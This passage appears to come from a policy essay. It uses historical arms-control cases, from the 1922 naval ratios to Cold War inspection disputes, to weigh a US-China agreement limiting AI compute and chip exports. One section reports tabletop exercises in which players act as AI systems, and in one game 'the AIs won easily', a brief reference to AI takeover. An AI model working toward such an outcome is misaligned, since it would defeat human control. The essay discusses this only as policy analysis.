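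But the United States gave up less under the Washington Naval Treaty than it appeared to. Senator William Borah was trying to stop battleship building by cutting the navy's funding. President Warren Harding wanted a plan "sufficiently drastic" to prove his good intentions to the country and to secure support in Congress if other governments balked. Costlow takes the sceptical view that the treaty endorsed cuts the governments already wanted. American codebreakers were also reading Japan's cables during the conference, which confirmed that Japan would accept 60 percent of the American tonnage. Even after the scrapping, the treaty entitled the United States to a larger fleet than Japan's.

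The offer still had substance. Kato Tomosaburo already wanted to stop the race, but he had to justify a smaller fleet at home, which was probably easier when the richest naval power was breaking up its newest ships.

### Two admirals named Kato

The delegation's chief naval expert, Vice-Admiral Kato Kanji, opposed the decision from the start. He held that a sovereign nation was entitled to parity, so 70 percent was already a concession. He also argued that equal limits in peacetime would put Japan at a disadvantage in war, because the United States could use its huge industry to build ships quickly once fighting began. By that reasoning, the United States needed fewer ships beforehand and Japan needed more. A follower in AI could make the same argument against a leader that controls the chip supply chain and could rebuild its stock of chips faster after a deal collapsed.

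Kato Kanji bypassed his chief, the minister, and wired his dissent to the naval staff in Tokyo. The minister had foreseen this and already had the approval of the government and of Japan's most revered admiral, Togo Heihachiro. On the day Japan accepted 60 percent, people saw Kato Kanji in tears, shouting, "As far as I am concerned, war with America starts now."

Kato Tomosaburo became prime minister in June 1922 and wanted to bring the naval staff firmly under the navy minister's control. But he had cancer, and he died in August 1923 before he could do so. By then Kato Kanji was vice-chief of the naval staff. A new defence policy in February 1923 had named the United States as the main hypothetical enemy of both the army and the navy, and had described a clash as inevitable. Younger officers also had grievances, since the navy had cut its personnel and admitted less than a fifth as many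 cadets in 1922 as in 1921.

*The Revolt against the Washington Treaty* (Asada, 1993) uses Japanese naval records to trace how this opposition grew through the 1920s. It was strongest on the Naval General Staff, which planned for war, while the leaders of the Navy Ministry defended arms limitation. The minister had won the argument in Washington by overruling his opponents, who continued to believe he was wrong.

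### From 70 percent to parity

In 1924 the United States banned Japanese immigration, which caused protests across Japan. Japan still stayed in the treaty and kept negotiating. The London Naval Conference of 1930 dealt with the smaller warships that the Washington treaty had left out, and Japan again asked for 70 percent. According to the National Diet Library's *London Naval Conference*, it got roughly that for these ships as a whole but only 60 percent for heavy cruisers, which the admirals cared about most. The Americans softened this by agreeing to build their own cruisers slowly, so that Japan would still have about 72 percent in 1935.

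Kato Kanji, now chief of the naval staff, tried to appeal to the Emperor. Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi got the treaty through only with the Emperor's backing. Six weeks later a gunman shot him, and he died months after that. Kato Kanji's allies then drove the treaty's supporters out of influential posts. The navy had also been courting the public. *Return to great power competition* describes how well-connected journalists argued each naval faction's case after 1922, and how the navy began making its own case in the press in mid-1933.

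In 1934 Japan demanded a "common upper limit" for the three largest navies. In the terms of the invented example, it had moved from asking for a better ratio to asking for an equal ceiling. The United States and Britain refused. In December Japan gave formal notice that it would leave the treaty, which therefore expired on 31 December 1936, as Time reported. Japanese delegates walked out of the last talks in January 1936.

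People disagreed about the cause even then. In 1934 Matsudaira Tsuneo, Japan's ambassador in London, told an American diplomat that Japanese hostility to the ratio came from the immigration law, which had branded the Japanese an inferior race. President Franklin Roosevelt thought this was a smokescreen. Oh also doubts that racial humiliation was enough, because the worst insults came in 1919 and 1924, yet Japan kept accepting lower ratios until 1930. Oh argues that the Depression discredited the moderate leaders and their whole programme, including cooperation with the West. Fatton (2017), in *Institutional Dynamics, Civil-Military Relations and Japan's 1936 Withdrawal from the Washington System*, blames Japan's institutions. A navy can be expected to oppose limits it thinks endanger the country, but the government should have been able to overrule it.

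These accounts fit together fairly well. The treaty survived resentment while confident leaders defended it and warships looked like a waste of money. Once the economy collapsed, that resentment gave the leaders' opponents a ready argument. By then, Dingman writes, the ratios had become measures of status as well as safety, and governments had begun to see warship spending as a way to revive growth.

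A permanent ratio for AI chips would carry the same danger. Plan A's final ratio of 1.75:1 is close to the 1.67:1 that Japan rejected. China would at least be reaching that ratio from a much weaker position, and a schedule that kept narrowing the gap might give it more reason to stay in the agreement. But it would also make the agreement harder to sell in Washington.

### China and the nuclear treaties

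China eventually joined an unequal arms treaty that it had first condemned. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 divides the world into states that may have nuclear weapons and states that may not. Beijing denounced it as discriminatory and as a way for the United States and the Soviet Union to protect their nuclear monopoly. In 1984 China joined the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear plants. China announced in August 1991 that it would join the treaty, and did so in March 1992.

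China's decision to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a weaker precedent than it first appears. The treaty counts any country that exploded a nuclear device before 1967 as a nuclear-weapon state, and China had done so in 1964. It therefore joined with privileged status and did not have to give up any warheads. By 1991 the treaty also helped China by keeping nuclear weapons away from its neighbours. The timing probably owed more to China's reputation. China was trying to escape its isolation after the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, and once France said in June 1991 that it would join, China was the only recognised nuclear power that had not committed to joining.

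The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty required a larger concession from China. It bans all nuclear test explosions, and China had carried out only 45 tests, against more than 1,000 by the United States. Like the freeze in the invented example, the ban would keep the follower at a lower level of knowledge. China dropped its demand for an exemption for "peaceful" explosions and signed the treaty on 24 September 1996, the day it opened for signature.

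One explanation for China's acceptance of the nuclear test ban is that it had finished testing. It kept testing during the negotiations and set off its last bomb on 29 July 1996, by which time it had probably learned much of what it needed for smaller warheads. Alastair Iain Johnston, a political scientist, argues in *Social States* (2008) that this doesn't fully explain the decision, because the ban still limited China's future weapons and nobody compensated it. He thinks Chinese leaders feared that China would be seen as the country that wrecked a popular treaty. Others stress outside pressure. Japan, for example, suspended grant aid in 1995 over China's tests.

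Reputation and pressure explain why China signed, and the final tests help explain why it could accept a ban. China has also avoided fully committing itself by never ratifying the treaty. The United States has not ratified it either, so the ban is not legally in force.

A follower may accept a freeze after reaching a level it considers sufficient. Such a level exists for nuclear weapons, because a country that can destroy a few of its enemy's cities can deter an attack without matching the enemy's arsenal. Nobody has identified a similar level for AI compute. This makes Beijing's complaint that a pause would leave it in second place harder to answer than its old complaint about nuclear tests.

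### Concessions that hurt

Each side in such a bargain also wonders whether the other is sincere. Political scientists who study "costly signals" argue that others will more readily believe a concession if it hurts the government making it, because an insincere government would be unwilling to accept the harm. The harm can be immediate, as when a government disbands troops, or it can come only if the government breaks its word, as when it signs a public treaty.

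Hughes's offer had an immediate cost, because the United States had already paid for much of the work on the ships it would scrap. But a state can lose money and keep its advantage. In the invented case, a leader that destroys half its chips gives up 5 million of them and still has five times the follower's computing power. The follower may see that the cut was expensive and still be just as afraid.

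During the Cold War, American officials often did not believe Soviet concessions, even ones that required sacrifice. Bowen (2021), in *Getting Your Message Across*, proposes that the officials judged a concession by whom it hurt. If it hurt the Soviet population or the state, the leaders could ignore the harm. If it angered the army, the security services or powerful Party members, the leaders were risking their own positions, and Americans took it more seriously. Bowen tested this idea with archival evidence on nine Soviet attempts to show peaceful intentions.

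| Soviet signal | Did American officials judge it sincere? |
|---|---|
| Disarmament proposal, May 1955 | No |
| Austrian State Treaty, 1955 | No |
| Troop cuts, 1956 | No |
| Troop cuts, 1960 | Yes |
| SALT I talks on nuclear arms | Yes |
| Basic Principles Agreement, 1972 | No |
| Helsinki Accords, 1975 | Yes |
| SALT II talks on nuclear arms | Yes |
| Troop cuts, 1988 | Yes |

The Helsinki talks illustrate the argument best. Moscow wanted the West to accept Europe's post-war borders, and Western European governments insisted that any agreement also cover human rights and the free movement of people and information. The KGB feared that agreeing to this would cause unrest at home. Henry Kissinger, who ran American foreign policy, had so little interest in the talks that he said "they can write it in Swahili for all I care". When Soviet leaders accepted almost all the Western demands in 1975,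 including those that threatened their control, Kissinger concluded that they were serious.

Bowen acknowledges that the theory does not fit every case. The Nixon administration almost completely discounted the Basic Principles Agreement, a statement on how the two powers should behave, even though Soviet leaders had tried to show that they were taking a political risk. Officials who believed a concession was genuine also did not always change their minds about the Soviet Union. For example, they thought the 1960 troop cuts were genuine but remained wary of Soviet aims.

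The dates suggest another explanation. All three signals from 1955 and 1956 failed, and five of the six later ones succeeded. John Foster Dulles, who tended to assume that weakness had forced Moscow to act, was secretary of state in those early years and had died by 1960. Bowen finds that officials' existing attitudes often led them to dismiss Soviet signals, but with only nine cases it is hard to separate Dulles's influence from that of Soviet politics.

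For AI, the study is most relevant to how Americans would interpret a Chinese concession. They would probably find a cap on compute more convincing if it visibly upset China's military or the technology companies the Party has promoted. Bowen did not study how an autocracy interprets a democracy's concessions, which would matter if the United States, as leader, made the first one.

A leader can also take so much political risk that a rival doubts the policy will last. In 1988 American officials believed that Mikhail Gorbachev was sincere about cutting his army, but they thought hardliners might overthrow him and reverse the policy. An American president who scrapped chips against the wishes of the Senate and the technology companies would suffer real political damage. Beijing might believe that president was sincere and still doubt that the next one would keep the bargain.

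## Pressure and concessions that changed a rival's answer

The Soviet Union rejected limits on missile defences in 1967 but signed a treaty accepting them in 1972. It rejected an American proposal on medium-range missiles in 1981 but accepted nearly the same terms in 1987. Before each reversal, the United States had begun to deploy the weapons it was offering to give up. People who favour pressure therefore cite these cases, though the details only partly support their view.

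### Missile defence, 1967 to 1972

In the mid-1960s the Soviet Union was building anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs) around Moscow to shoot down incoming warheads. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, thought such defences would speed up the arms race. If one side could stop some missiles, the other would build more, and missiles cost less than the interceptors needed to stop them. Congress and the military chiefs wanted an American system too, but McNamara persuaded President Lyndon Johnson to try for an agreement first.

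In June 1967, at Glassboro, New Jersey, Johnson and McNamara urged the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, to accept limits on missile defences. According to McNamara's later account, Kosygin replied angrily that defence was moral and offence immoral, and that if the Americans wanted limits, they could start with offensive missiles.

That September McNamara announced Sentinel, a light defence officially aimed at China. On 24 June 1968 the Senate rejected an attempt to delay its funding. Three days later the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, said Moscow was ready to discuss limits on both offensive and defensive weapons. The two sides had been corresponding about talks for more than a year, and governments rarely reverse a major policy in three days. This casts doubt on the view, held by supporters of the American system, that the vote led to Gromyko's statement.

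The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia delayed the talks until November 1969. By then Richard Nixon had replaced Sentinel with Safeguard, which would first protect American missile silos. In August 1969 the Senate split 50–50 on an amendment to stop Safeguard. The tie defeated the amendment, and Vice President Spiro Agnew added a 51st vote against it.

Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty in Moscow on 26 May 1972. It allowed each country two sites with 100 interceptors each, and the two countries later cut this to one site. Soviet negotiators had wanted a treaty on defences alone, but the Americans insisted on limiting offensive missiles too, so the two leaders also signed a five-year freeze on long-range missile launchers. The United States had stopped adding land-based launchers in 1967, while the Soviet Union was still building them quickly. The freeze is the best evidence that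 Safeguard worked as a bargaining chip, because it limited a Soviet build-up that the United States wasn't matching.

The Soviet Union reversed its position under the same leaders, Brezhnev and Kosygin, but in different circumstances. It now faced a race in a technology where America was stronger. Its own missile defence system worked poorly, and it built only about half the launchers planned for Moscow. By about 1970 it had also caught up in land-based missiles, so a freeze would no longer leave it behind. And Soviet scientists had been discussing missile defence with American colleagues for years, at the Pugwash conferences and elsewhere. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista gives these contacts much of the credit for persuading Moscow of McNamara's argument.

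American pressure probably helped, but it wasn't overwhelming. Half the Senate had voted to stop the Safeguard missile defense system, and Moscow might have waited for Congress to cancel it. The Soviets signed anyway, which suggests they had come to want the limit for its own sake, or at least did not want to rely on the Senate to stop Safeguard.

The pressure also continued after it had served its purpose. The United States had developed missiles with several warheads each, partly to overwhelm the Moscow defences, and began deploying them in 1970. The 1972 agreements limited the defences and the launchers but not the warheads, whose numbers kept rising for years. But the House voted to close Safeguard's only site in October 1975, the day after it became fully operational.

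### Missiles in Europe, 1979 to 1987

In 1976 the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach all of Western Europe. On 12 December 1979 NATO decided to deploy 572 American missiles in Europe (108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 cruise missiles), starting in 1983. It offered to negotiate in the meantime. Moscow at first refused to talk unless NATO dropped the plan, but gave up that condition in July 1980.

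In November 1981 Ronald Reagan proposed that neither side have land-based intermediate-range missiles. The United States would cancel its planned deployment in Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped its SS-20s and two older types of missile. Moscow would have had to destroy missiles it already had in return for NATO not deploying new ones. Some of Reagan's officials liked the proposal because they expected Moscow to refuse it, which it did.

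The two chief negotiators, Paul Nitze and Yuli Kvitsinsky, worked out a compromise of their own during a walk in the woods near Geneva, but both governments rejected it.

| Date | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | No medium-range missiles on either side | Moscow refused |
| July 1982 | 75 launchers each in Europe, and no Pershing IIs | Both governments refused |
| December 1982 | 162 Soviet missiles in Europe, to match Britain's and France's, and no new American ones | Washington refused |
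| October 1986 | None in Europe and 100 warheads each elsewhere, if Reagan restricted his missile-defence programme | Washington refused the condition |
| December 1987 | None anywhere, including shorter-range missiles | Both signed |

On 22 November 1983 the West German parliament approved the deployment. The next day the Soviet delegation walked out of the Geneva talks. The two sides did not agree to resume negotiations until January 1985. Mikhail Gorbachev came to power that March.

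At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Gorbachev and Reagan nearly agreed to limit intermediate-range missiles, but Gorbachev tied the deal to limits on Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative. He dropped that condition in February 1987. He then also agreed to give up shorter-range missiles, of which the Soviet Union had many more, and in July he gave up the last 100 warheads it had planned to keep. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, signed on 8 December 1987, banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres and let each side inspect the other's compliance. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles under the treaty, and the United States destroyed 846.

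### What changed Moscow's answer

The case that pressure worked starts from the weakness of the 1981 offer. Until NATO had missiles in place, Moscow could hope the American deployment would fail even if it kept its SS-20s. After 1983 it faced Pershing IIs that it believed could hit Soviet targets in about ten minutes, and Gorbachev later compared them to a pistol held to the country's head. He had a strong reason to want them removed, and to achieve that he had to scrap the SS-20s.

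But Gorbachev's predecessors, Yuri Andropov and Konstantin Chernenko, were under much the same pressure, and they walked out over the same missiles rather than give in. Gorbachev also conceded more than the missiles forced him to. He accepted the destruction of the SS-23, for example, although his military said its range was too short for the treaty to cover.

Economic strain is a weaker explanation for this treaty. The Soviet economy was already stagnating when Brezhnev turned down the zero option, and scrapping these missiles saved little money. But the strain did give Gorbachev a reason to want calmer relations with the West, which would let him spend less on the military as a whole.

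Peace movements affected both sides. Western European governments needed an offer of talks to make the deployment acceptable at home, and West German Social Democrats and protesters were calling for a "zero solution" before Reagan adopted it. But the protests probably encouraged Moscow to hold out until 1983, since it might get the American missiles cancelled without giving up any of its own.

The deployment gave Washington something to trade, and Gorbachev was willing to trade. It also helped that NATO had said from the beginning that it would negotiate, and that Reagan's zero offer had been public since 1981, so Gorbachev knew what the other side was asking for when he wanted a deal.

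The ABM case is closer to today's AI rivalry than the INF case is, because the country with better technology pressed the one that was behind. In the INF case, the Soviet Union had more missiles, and NATO pressed it by starting to catch up. The AI equivalent of the INF case would be a Chinese build-up that frightened Washington into accepting a cap.

### The throttling proposal

Chinese officials know this history and may draw their own lesson from it. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, an opinion column from May 2026, recounts a conversation in Beijing. The American columnist said that Washington and Moscow took over ten years after the 1962 Cuban missile crisis to start working together on nuclear risks. A Chinese counterpart replied that this "did not end well for the Soviet Union".

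In October 2026 Salib and Goldstein argued that the United States must offer China a mutual deal to slow AI development, because China will not accept one that leaves it permanently in second place. They also argued that the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle China's access to what it needs for computing if China refuses. A Chinese leader who refuses a deal now can hope to catch up, but if Washington throttled the supply, refusing would mean falling further behind.

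The terms a rival is offered matter as much as the threats it faces. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a follower with a 20 percent chance of winning the race keeps to a joint pause only if C, its fear of catastrophe, is at least about 3.1. If a throttle cut that chance to 10 percent and the pause then froze it there, the threshold would rise to about 3.7. A pause that gave both countries equal chances would lower it to about 1.6. So if Washington throttles first and then proposes to freeze the result, it gives Beijing more reason to cheat.

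Washington's power to threaten China depends on how many chips China can make for itself. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, estimates what the ratio of America's installed compute to all the compute available to Chinese firms, at home or abroad, would be in two scenarios. In one, Trump makes deals and lets Chinese firms rent capacity from American cloud companies. In the other, Washington stops smuggling and unlicensed rentals and withdraws permission to sell H200 chips.

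| American policy | 2027 | 2030, if China's chip output grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deal-making | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict enforcement could widen China's gap greatly or only modestly by 2030, depending on what Chinese factories can produce. A threat of strict enforcement would therefore be more reliable in 2027 than in 2030. Rhodium thinks a muddle between the two policies is most likely, because Washington fears Chinese retaliation and Trump's advisers disagree.

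### Does pressure speed up self-sufficiency?

Critics reply that cutting China off from American chips teaches it to manage without them. Brookings' *Ball game's over* gives the example of the Chinese technology company Huawei, which developed its own semiconductors after Washington cut off its access to American ones, and in 2023 announced a phone with an advanced processor made in China. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) finds that the controls raised costs and made computing power harder to buy, but Chinese AI developers responded with more efficient models and software. DeepSeek, for example, trained its V3 and R1 models on H800s, chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier American rules.

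Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, makes the same argument from the seller's side. On this view, continued sales keep China dependent on American computing, which Washington can later threaten to cut off.

China is still far from self-sufficient in AI chips. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* cites a report that Huawei would make only 750,000 of its newest AI chips in a year, less than 1 percent of the computing capacity its American competitors produce. Chinese state media partly accept this. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) quotes Chinese analysts who say that tighter controls could partly constrain access to advanced computing but could also speed the move to domestic chips.

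Both sides can be right over different periods, because pressure hurts China now but gives Beijing a reason to build factories that will weaken the next round of pressure. NATO could destroy its Pershings when Moscow agreed to a deal, but if Washington restores chip sales after a deal, China will still have its new factories. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out that chip controls may slow the training of later models but can't stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing one it has already finished.

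### The November rule

Washington increased the pressure in November 2026 by closing a loophole. Chinese companies that could not import the best American chips had been renting them in data centres in other countries. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. Data centres that already provide such power have 90 days to get a licence. Advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences, though many American-owned buyers are exempt.

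The rule sets the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. On the assumptions used earlier for 16 chips, 760 of them could do a training run as large as DeepSeek-V3's in about six and a half weeks. Chinese firms could therefore still train models of last year's standard abroad, and the rule mostly obstructs much larger projects. *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs* (Stan, 2026) reports two other gaps. Chinese firms may still use the chips for content recommendation systems and rent capacity inside the United States.

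According to *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole* (Wang, 2026), the rule gives the commerce secretary wide discretion over which buyers need more safeguards, so Washington could tighten or relax it in response to what China does. But the announcement by the Commerce Department's export-control bureau (BIS, 2026) describes the rule only as a way to stop companies getting round existing restrictions, and doesn't name anything China could do to have it lifted. Washington has made no offer about chips like the one NATO made to Moscow in 1979, when it said it was open to negotiating the number of missiles it deployed.

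Some supporters of strict controls do not want to trade them away. In Rhodium's account, Anthropic and many hawks believe America can risk slowing its own AI development only if controls also slow China. Chip controls would serve in place of an agreement. That may be a reasonable way to gain time, but it requires America to keep the controls, whereas Salib and Goldstein's plan requires China to believe America would give them up.

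The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. China's foreign ministry accused Washington of breaking the "consensus" between the two governments and promised "necessary measures". Xi still met Trump, and the two reached their understanding on military AI, so this much pressure didn't end the talks. It didn't produce a limit on compute either, but there is no public sign that Washington asked for one.

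### Selling chips as a concession

Washington has also tried loosening its controls. In August 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia and AMD sell certain AI chips to China in return for 15 percent of the revenue, after asking for 20 percent (Bauerle Danzman, *A Strategy of Extraction*, 2026). In December it approved sales of the more capable H200. The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) argued that America was getting little in return for chips that China did not want.

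Chris McGuire, a former Biden official who wants constraints on China's AI, made the opposite complaint. AlterNet's *Trump chip deal with China 'a complete own goal'* quotes his warning that the sales would triple the computing power China adds in the following year. But Chinese buyers had held back on guidance from Beijing, and it is hard to threaten a government with the loss of chips it is already telling its companies not to buy. The companies themselves are keener to buy, and AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* mentions reported orders for more than 2 million H200s.

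Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggested that chip sales would be more useful if Washington limited the numbers and used each shipment as leverage, as it had done in the Middle East, where it made a big announcement and then released exports slowly. AI Frontiers proposes pegging the quality of exported chips to what Chinese factories can make, and managing the quantity to keep a fixed American advantage. This plan resembles the naval ratios of 1922, except that Washington would set the ratio alone. China would have little reason to accept it as a concession, since the plan's purpose is to keep China behind.

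These sales don't show whether China would accept limits in return for chips, because they were made in return for a share of the revenue. A proper test would be to offer China a known number of chips for a specific step, such as declaring all large data centres, and to stop the shipments if it didn't take that step.

### What China can withhold

China can also put pressure on the United States by restricting supplies, because it produces much of the world's critical minerals, including rare earths for magnets and the gallium and germanium used in semiconductors. In 2025 the two countries rapidly escalated their trade and technology restrictions and then negotiated to roll them back. Just Security's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026) reports that the Trump administration then held off on new export controls or sanctions over Chinese cyberespionage because it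 feared upsetting the truce. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* describes an earlier American reversal, on sales of Nvidia's H20 chip, as an implicit admission that China's leverage works.

Stan describes the truce as an unwritten bargain in which Washington holds off on new technology curbs and China keeps exporting the minerals. The November rule strained it. China's one-year suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to end on 27 November, and the ban would have resumed if China had done nothing. On 24 November China extended the suspension, but only until 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). A separate ban on sales to American military users stayed in force.

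A Chinese trade researcher quoted in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) called the extension a sign of "continued goodwill and flexibility". The extension also means Beijing must decide again in two months instead of twelve. The shorter period looks like a warning, though China may just want to align the date with other negotiations.

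Counter-leverage makes the throttling plan harder on Washington, which would have to accept shortages of its own while it waited for Beijing to give in. But it could also help an agreement last, because if each country can quickly hurt the other's industry, each can punish cheating without force.

### Two tabletop exercises

AI Futures Project, the group behind Plan A, runs tabletop exercises in which people play governments, companies and AI systems. A player in two of them described opposite results.

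In the first, the American government was far more worried about AI, and more competent, than most people expect. It led an international agreement to pause for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. China had good reason to agree, because otherwise America would keep racing, probably win, and accept the risk from the AI. Almost any deal that gave China a share of the future was better for China than that.

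In the second game, China was the worried and competent player. It regarded both human extinction and American dominance as unacceptable, while the other players behaved as they thought their real counterparts would. China had fewer chips and less influence abroad, and it could offer little to an American government that did not share its fears. Even partners such as Brazil would not back its proposal because they were afraid to oppose the United States, and the AIs won easily.

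Two games, known from one player's account, are very little evidence of how often either approach would work. The games also differed in more than leadership. The first assumed that the country with the most chips wanted to stop, which is the hardest thing to achieve in reality. The person playing the AIs also drew the AIs' goals from a range that included harmless ones, so luck may have affected who won. The second game began only about nine months before superintelligence, and a China that had pressed for a deal years earlier might have done better. Kokotajlo also thought China could have been bolder.

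The games are more useful for showing how informed players reason about bargaining. The players thought the American lead was enough to get China to negotiate without a new threat, as long as Washington wanted a deal. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that this would slow China as well, because Chinese progress largely builds on American progress. But if Scher and colleagues are right that the nearest Chinese company could catch up within about six months of an American halt, Washington would have little time to wait for China's answer before losing its lead.

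## How states that refused inspection came to allow it

If the United States and China limited compute, each would probably have to let the other's inspectors into its data centres. Neither has offered to. The Soviet Union also kept foreign inspectors out for most of the Cold War, yet by July 1988 American inspectors were working full time at the gate of a Soviet missile factory.

### Why even an honest state may refuse

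In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that even honest states keep inspectors out because inspections reveal more than whether a state is complying. Someone who checks a military base for banned weapons also learns how to attack the base. Coe and Vaynman think the usual explanation for the rarity of arms control, fear of cheating, is incomplete, since a state that means to comply can prove it by letting its rival inspect, and inspectors cost little compared with an arms race.

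They set this out in a model of two states, one that might arm in secret and one that watches it. A secret attempt to arm costs *k* and has a probability λ of succeeding in any one period. If it fails, the watching state still detects it with probability τ. Leaving out a small discount for future payoffs, a deal can hold only if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

S is what the deal saves the two states by preventing an arms race or a war, and it is the most the watching state can offer as a reward for compliance. G is how much better off the cheater would be with the new weapons than after getting caught. The left side is therefore the reward a cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

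Suppose S is 2, G is 10, *k* is 0.2 and λ is 10 percent. The watching state then needs at least a 33 percent chance of detecting an attempt. If the cheater could arm twice as fast, so that λ is 20 percent, the watching state would need at least an 88 percent chance. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement.

Sometimes spies and satellites are enough to catch cheating, and the two states can sign an agreement without inspectors. Otherwise the inspected state has to open up. The more it reveals, the better its rival's prospects in a war or an arms race, and beyond some point the rival would gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the deal. The inspected state won't open up that far. This limit is the security requirement, and a deal with inspectors is possible only if they can catch cheating within it. Without the limit, the states could always make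 a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, because they could put inspectors everywhere.

How much inspection would reveal depends on the weapon and the country. Plants that make nuclear explosives are few, large and slow, and they contain few other secrets. Building the explosives into a bomb is quick and could happen at any of dozens of military bases, so a ban on it would need far more intrusive inspection. A country with a free press and privately owned factories has less left to hide than one where the army runs the plants.

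Battleships took years to build in open shipyards, so the countries that signed the Washington treaty in 1922 could use spies and newspapers to check each other's compliance. Limits on armies and aircraft would have needed inspectors, which Britain refused to allow. Its military stocks had run so low that the head of the Admiralty feared inspection would expose the "bareness of the cupboard".

Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors. The inspectors wanted to see Saddam Hussein's palaces and the security office that protected him, while the United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him. The CIA had already penetrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. If Beijing refuses inspectors, Washington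 could easily conclude that China is hiding something, and that conclusion could also be wrong.

### Three inspections or seven

The Soviet Union originally favoured inspection. In 1928 it proposed a disarmament treaty with an international control commission that would exclude military officers and big shareholders in arms factories. The United States was strongly opposed and told its negotiators that it would not tolerate inspection by foreign bodies. Kokeyev and Androsov, Soviet foreign ministry officials who give their side's account in *Verification* (1990), attribute the later Soviet refusals to military weakness. In 1955 Eisenhower proposed "open skies", under which each country could photograph the other from the air. Moscow refused because the photographs would help the United States aim its much larger nuclear arsenal.

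The same fear was central to the talks on a nuclear test ban. Seismographs could not always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors might have to visit the site. In 1958 experts from both sides proposed a network of 170 monitoring posts, which they thought could detect 90 percent of underground tests down to five kilotons. Even with such a network, unexplained tremors might lead to as many as 100 requests for inspection a year, according to the CIA's *Policing Nuclear Test Ban*.

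Negotiators then spent years arguing over the number of inspections. In August 1960 the Soviet Union offered three a year, while the United States proposed 20, according to TIME's *Test Ban Chronology*. In November 1961 the Soviet Union withdrew its offer, saying the West wanted to send in "NATO spies". By the end of 1962 Khrushchev was again open to two or three. The Americans came down to between eight and ten, and in February 1963 to seven. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) reports that Kennedy would have considered six or even five.

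The American figure of 20 came from a plan to sample 20 percent of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory. When Washington halved the figure as a concession, the Soviet negotiator Nikolai Fedorenko replied that the cut proved the earlier number had no foundation, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin*.

The two sides' proposals differed by only a few inspection visits, but they disagreed about the purpose of those visits. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered "that we were in a relatively weak position". His suspicion of inspection had some basis, because Eisenhower had seen it partly as a way to open Soviet society to outside observers. Kennedy and Khrushchev eventually left underground tests out of the treaty, so they no longer needed inspectors.

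Satellites later gave the United States and the Soviet Union another way to avoid intrusive inspections. In 1964 the United States proposed freezing the number of missiles, with inspections that its own officials privately thought too revealing, but no agreement followed. By 1972 American satellites could count missile silos, and the SALT I agreement limited launchers, which satellites could see, instead of the missiles inside them.

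### The Soviet reversal

Soviet policy on inspection changed under Mikhail Gorbachev. In February 1986 a Soviet general said his country would destroy its SS-20 missiles in Europe in front of international inspectors if NATO did the same, according to Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986). That August the Politburo debated inspections of conventional forces. Oleg Grinevsky, who led the Soviet delegation at a 35-nation security conference in Stockholm, argued that Moscow would learn useful things about American forces. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the general staff, objected that foreigners would learn how weak and disorganised Soviet divisions were and "see all that shame". The politicians outvoted him, and he went to discuss inspections with the Americans.

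The Stockholm agreement of September 1986 required states to announce exercises of at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks six weeks ahead. States also could not refuse an inspection until they had accepted three that year (Stockholm Conference, 1986), the same number the Soviet Union had offered for nuclear tests in 1960. The agreement was the first East-West accord in which Moscow accepted inspection of military activities on its own territory. Inspectors learn less from watching exercises than from counting missiles, though, and Reagan said that agreements to cut forces would need very different provisions (Reagan Library, 1986).

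### American second thoughts

In the first round of talks on medium-range missiles, from 1980 to 1983, the United States asked for inspections "anytime, anywhere". Satellites could not track these missiles, which were small and moved on trucks. Throughout the Cold War, American officials had expected Moscow to reject inspections, and had sometimes proposed inspections they would not have considered safe at home. A Soviet refusal gave them the moral high ground and meant they did not have to think much about Soviet inspectors in American factories.

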